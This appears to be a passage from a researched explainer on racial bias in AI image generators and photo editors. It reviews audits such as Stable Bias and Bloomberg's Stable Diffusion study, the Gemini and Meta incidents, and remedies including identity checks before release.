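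Newer closed models still lose a person's likeness over repeated edits. In *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026) scored resemblance on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Over four successive edits, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 fell from about 0.71 to 0.53, and Nano Banana 2 fell from 0.65 to 0.50. The researchers work for Phota Labs, which sells a product meant to fix this problem and so has a commercial interest in finding a large drop. The roughly 300 people in the test had varied ethnic backgrounds, but the published averages combine them all, so the results can't be compared by ethnicity.

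AI editing can also remove features unrelated to race. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) reports that AI editing smoothed away the signs of Rhiannon Morgan's rare skin condition in a workplace photo, and that BBC Wales found several AI tools removing visible differences from people's pictures. This would make sense if editors pull faces towards a common type, because the faces furthest from that type would change the most.

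Strangers may not notice all of these losses. For one part of their study, Ren and colleagues accepted judgments only from the people in the photos or those who knew them, because a stranger can miss the details that make a face recognisable. The 30 human raters in the test by Seo and colleagues did not know the people in the portraits, and only one identified as Asian. They could have missed changes to an East Asian face that the person pictured would have noticed at once, as Wang did.

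## The wider argument over racial bias in image generators

Most research on bias in image tools concerns images of invented people rather than edited photos of real ones, as Saravanan and colleagues pointed out in 2023, so press coverage of Wang's picture drew on audits of text-to-image generation. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI had already acknowledged in April 2022 that DALL-E 2 showed too many people who looked white.

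### Two audits from 2023

In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues tested DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion. They asked each system for a "photo portrait" of people in 150 occupations, both with no adjective and with each of 20 adjectives such as "ambitious" or "compassionate". Each system produced ten pictures per prompt, for a total of 31,500.

The researchers did not want to assign a race to people who don't exist, so they compared the occupation pictures with a reference set. They made this set from 68 prompts that named various combinations of ethnicity and gender, or left one or both out. Software grouped similar-looking reference pictures into clusters, and the researchers matched each occupation picture to the nearest cluster.

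In the published version, which covers 146 occupations, Luccioni and colleagues compared the results with US labour statistics. In the 20% of occupations with the most Black workers, 22.1% of the workforce is Black. For those occupations, clusters associated with Black people held 16.8% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 16.1% from version 2 and 4.5% from DALL-E 2. These percentages don't directly count the Black people pictured, because the clusters also contain pictures from other prompts, but the gap between DALL-E 2 and the rest is too large for that to explain.

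Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023) tested only Stable Diffusion. Reporters generated 5,100 pictures, 300 for each of 14 jobs (half of them well paid) and 300 each for "inmate", "drug dealer" and "terrorist". They averaged the colour of the facial skin in each picture and placed it on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use. They counted types 1 to 3 as lighter skin and types 4 to 6 as darker.

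Lighter-skinned people dominated the pictures for every well-paid job. This was close to reality for CEOs and lawyers, since more than 80% of the pictures showed people with lighter skin and more than 80% of Americans in those jobs are white. The model was much further off for fast-food workers. It gave darker skin to 70% of them, while 70% of the real workers are white. Bloomberg acknowledged that skin tone is not race. Many East Asian people would count as lighter-skinned on this scale, so the analysis can't show whether Stable Diffusion left out people who look like Wang.

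Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, replied that all AI models have biases that reflect their training data. It planned to develop models for different countries and cultures, but had not started training them.

### Where the 97% figure comes from

The most widely repeated figure from *Stable Bias* is 97%. The blog post *See how biased AI image models are* quotes MIT Technology Review as reporting that DALL-E 2 "generated white men 97% of the time" for prompts like "CEO" or "director", but *Stable Bias* did not count white men.

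Luccioni and colleagues reported that over 97% of DALL-E 2's pictures for each of these two jobs fell into a single cluster out of 12, which they described as mostly "white" and "man". About 57% of the reference pictures in that cluster came from prompts containing "White" or "Caucasian", 29% from prompts that named no ethnicity, and the rest from prompts that named other ethnicities. For gender, 56% came from prompts for a man and 42% from prompts that left gender open. A picture of a light-skinned Latino man in a suit could easily have been placed in this cluster.

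The figure also covers every version of the prompt, from "ambitious CEO" to "compassionate CEO", and applies only to DALL-E 2. It is still strong evidence of a skew. At most six of the 210 pictures for each job looked more like one of the other clusters, which included all those that came mainly from prompts for women. But the figure measures visual similarity, and "97% white men" misstates it as a count of the pictures by race and gender.

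### Do newer generators do better?

It isn't clear that newer image generators are free of racial bias, and with the plainest prompts they appear not to be. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) asked two commercial models for "a person", "someone", "an individual" and "a human being", adding only the word "photorealistic". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the first Nano Banana, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 each made 1,600 pictures. Face-analysis software classified 95.9% of Google's people and 96.9% of OpenAI's as white. It found six Asian people among the 3,200 pictures. Google's model produced a fairly wide range of skin tones, so the software may have classified some ambiguous faces as white, but it would have to be wrong very often to hide a balanced mix.

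Results vary more when the prompt gives some context. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, used 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames, with 100 pictures for each. They tested three fast, cheap models and compared the apparent race of the people with US census data, using this measure:

D = ½ · Σ |p − q|

Here p is a racial group's share of the pictures, q is its share in the census data, and the sum runs over all the groups. D is the fraction of pictures that would have to change group to match the census. It averaged 0.31 for both Google's Imagen 4 Fast and Flux Schnell, and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Imagen and Flux showed too many white people, while Stable Diffusion showed too few and made too many of its CEOs Asian. All three showed too few Black people.

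Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared four generations of Stable Diffusion across 20 occupations. The share of images showing white people rose from 56.7% in version 1.5 to 62.0% in version 3 Medium, while the share showing Asian people fell from 18.0% to 15.2%. The changes are modest and the study focused on gender, but these results show no improvement in racial variety as the models improved.

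Outside researchers have also tested Playground v2.5, which Playground released the year after Wang's post. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) tested five models, including v2.5, and found systematic bias. *BiasIG* (2026) tested eight and found that Playground's model and all the others except the oldest were fairly balanced by sex but did poorly on racial diversity. Gupta and Brown got 81% men from Stable Diffusion XL, which *BiasIG* also tested, so the finding on sex may depend on the prompts.

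A generator that showed every group equally often could still make some groups look more attractive than others. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) named a race or nationality in most of their prompts and used software to score the attractiveness of the faces. All 27 generators produced higher-scoring faces for white people than for Black people on both main measures. The average gap was 0.61 standard deviations on one measure and 0.74 on the other, compared with 0.23 and 0.38 in photographs of real people, so bias in the scoring software explains only part of it. Korean faces, not white ones, scored highest on one of the measures.

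Alvero and colleagues also ran a mock hiring exercise with 570 people. Participants who had seen very attractive AI-generated faces put 72.5% of a set of real candidates forward for interview, compared with 77.4% among those who had seen ordinary photos. This suggests that generated pictures might affect the people choosing candidates, which is a different risk from Wang's worry about software choosing candidates who looked white.

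### Inventing a person and altering one

When an image generator invents people, racial bias appears only across many pictures, and a single picture of a white CEO isn't wrong in itself. Measuring the bias requires a view on what the racial mix should be. Mucher and colleagues used the US census as a benchmark but declined to call it the right answer. Others might prefer the world's population or equal shares for each group.

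An edited photo comes with its own benchmark: the person in the upload, who can object to the result.

A tool can therefore pass one kind of test and fail the other. A generator that drew people from five racial groups equally often would do very well in an audit of invented people, but an editor that replaced Wang's face with a random draw from it would still change her race four times out of five. An editor that copied faces faithfully would keep her race even if nearly all the people it invented were white. The audits matter to her case because they indicate what a model is likely to fill in when it fails to preserve the original face.

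### The arguments about Wang's picture

Many people online denied that the picture showed any bias, often arguing that Wang had written a bad prompt. A commenter on a forum thread about Business Insider's story made much the same point as Doshi, that the tool matched labels to pictures and could not follow instructions. A Reddit commenter whom Luu quotes added that "Linkedin" would produce the average woman on LinkedIn, not the AI's idea of a professional. Neither this nor Doshi's explanation accounts for why the new face was white, and blaming "Linkedin" instead of "professional" only attributes the skew to a different word.

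Other commenters argued that the model was simply mirroring its training pictures. Most stock photos of professionals show white people, they said, and Asian people are a small minority in the United States, so a model trained on such pictures will usually draw someone white. Luu replied that a quick image search for professional stock photos turned up quite a few people who weren't white. He also saw no reason for an internet service to assume that every user is a typical American.

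The generators also misrepresent society. Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues found in *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) that Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 were more biased against women and African Americans than either labour statistics or Google's image results. Bloomberg's findings on images of fast-food workers also suggest this. But neither comparison used the training images, so a model could misrepresent society while still reproducing those images accurately.

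Luu's main objection holds even if a model accurately reflects what is most common. If he asked a garage's chatbot to book him in for winter tyres and the garage changed his oil instead, because oil changes are the most common appointment, everyone would call that a bug. Knowing the cause wouldn't make it acceptable. He grants that the fault may be much harder to fix in an AI model, but that doesn't mean the software works as it should. In three Reddit threads about autocorrect errors, he found that only 2 of 255 comments, both from the same person, denied there was a bug. He writes that it isn't unusual for half the commenters to deny it when the software is generative AI.

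A third group pointed out that many popular Stable Diffusion models favour Asian women. One commenter said this was true of almost half of the models not built for anime. This is a fair objection to any claim that image generators always leave Asian people out, and Mucher and colleagues support it with their finding of a surplus of Asian CEOs. But when Luu followed the commenter's link, he found a site full of smutty pictures, many of them of young Asian women. A model that sexualises Asian women doesn't make up for one that turns an Asian woman white when she wants a photo for work.

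One could also argue that models should expose society's bias rather than hide it. Mucher and colleagues give the example of US lawyers, only 5% of whom are Black. A generator that showed a more equal profession would misrepresent it, and people might think the problem had gone away. Wang felt that her picture made an unspoken expectation visible. But viewers can't tell from the pictures which part of the skew comes from society and which part the model has added, and researchers can study an uncorrected model without a company selling it to the public. The argument is weaker still for edited photos, because changing one woman's face doesn't show how many lawyers or executives look like her.

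### What happened when Google and Meta got it wrong

In February 2024, Google's Gemini generated images of Black and Asian Nazi soldiers and of Native Americans dressed as Vikings, as GZERO Media's *AI struggles with gender and race* recounts. Google paused the generation of people on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote in a blog post that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Luu notes that Gemini's images caused far more outrage than Google's earlier mistakes in the other direction, such as Google Photos labelling Black people as gorillas in 2015.

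Two years later, Balestri found no Black or Asian people in 1,600 pictures from Google's model. He used Google's programming interface, which may lack adjustments that the company makes in its app, but the model itself evidently still produced white people by default.

On 3 April 2024, Mia Sato of The Verge reported that Meta's image generator could not show an Asian man with a white woman. It made everyone Asian, even when the prompt specified another race. According to GZERO Media, the tool did eventually produce an Asian woman with a much older white man. *BiasIG* found that the models it tested had trouble composing scenes with several people, so Meta's model may have been applying the word "Asian" to everyone in the picture, though that wouldn't explain why one pairing was harder to produce than the other.

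The next day, the same prompts briefly produced no Asian people, Sato wrote in a follow-up listed in the AI Incident Database's *Meta AI Image Generator Reportedly Fails to Accurately Represent Interracial Relationships*. Meta may have blocked the prompts while it worked on a fix, but the entry includes no statement from the company. The OECD's *Meta's AI Image Generator Criticized for Racial Bias in Depicting Mixed-Race Couples* links to reports from dozens of outlets but also includes no statement from Meta.

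Adding diversity makes sense when a prompt leaves race open. But history had already determined the race of the Nazi soldiers, and the user's own words had specified the race of the couples. Wang's uploaded photo showed hers, so a correction like Gemini's could have given her another wrong face.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it can't fix | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
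| Better training pictures | Skewed defaults | An editor that doesn't copy the face | The developer |
| Hidden prompt changes | Too little variety when race is left open | Edits of a particular person | The developer, though users live with the mistakes |
| Identity checks before release | Faulty edits going unnoticed | The fault itself, until someone acts on the result | The developer or the company selling the tool |
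| Better user prompts | The picture at hand | The default for everyone else | Users, especially those the default doesn't resemble |

Changing the training pictures addresses the likely source of the skew, but it is slow and can make bias worse. Luccioni and colleagues recount that OpenAI found this when it filtered explicit material out of DALL-E 2's training data. They also tested 11 popular models that developers had adapted from Stable Diffusion and found that some produced more diverse pictures than others. A company may therefore be able to improve a finished model without collecting billions of new pictures.

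Hidden prompt changes take much less work, because the company only adds words to the prompt before it reaches the model. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, noticed OpenAI altering their prompts and suggested that this might explain why DALL-E favoured women. The method can replace one skew with another, and it makes audits harder because researchers can't tell what the model would have produced from the user's own words.

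Identity checks would have protected Wang most directly. Before release, a company could run the same edits on portraits of people from many groups and measure how often their apparent race changes. This doesn't need many portraits. If a tool changes the race of one Asian person in ten, the chance that it changes none in 50 independent test portraits of Asian people is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For a fault that affects one person in a hundred, about 300 portraits give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

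Luu writes that even the richest companies regularly release models without basic checks for bias. He doubts that the common proposal of more diverse teams would solve this, because noticing a fault doesn't make a company fix it. He points out that plenty of people who work on Google Maps drive, yet its rush-hour estimates stayed wrong in the same way for years.

Users can write better prompts without the company's help, so this is the only remedy available to someone who needs a photo today. Describing the face reduced race changes in recent editors, but white users had almost nothing to gain from the extra work. When the person in the image is invented, even hinting at a group can introduce stereotypes, as with Ricci's professors of Chinese history. Stanford HAI's *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), a policy brief on Stable Diffusion and DALL-E, reports substantial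 stereotyping whether or not the prompt mentions a group.
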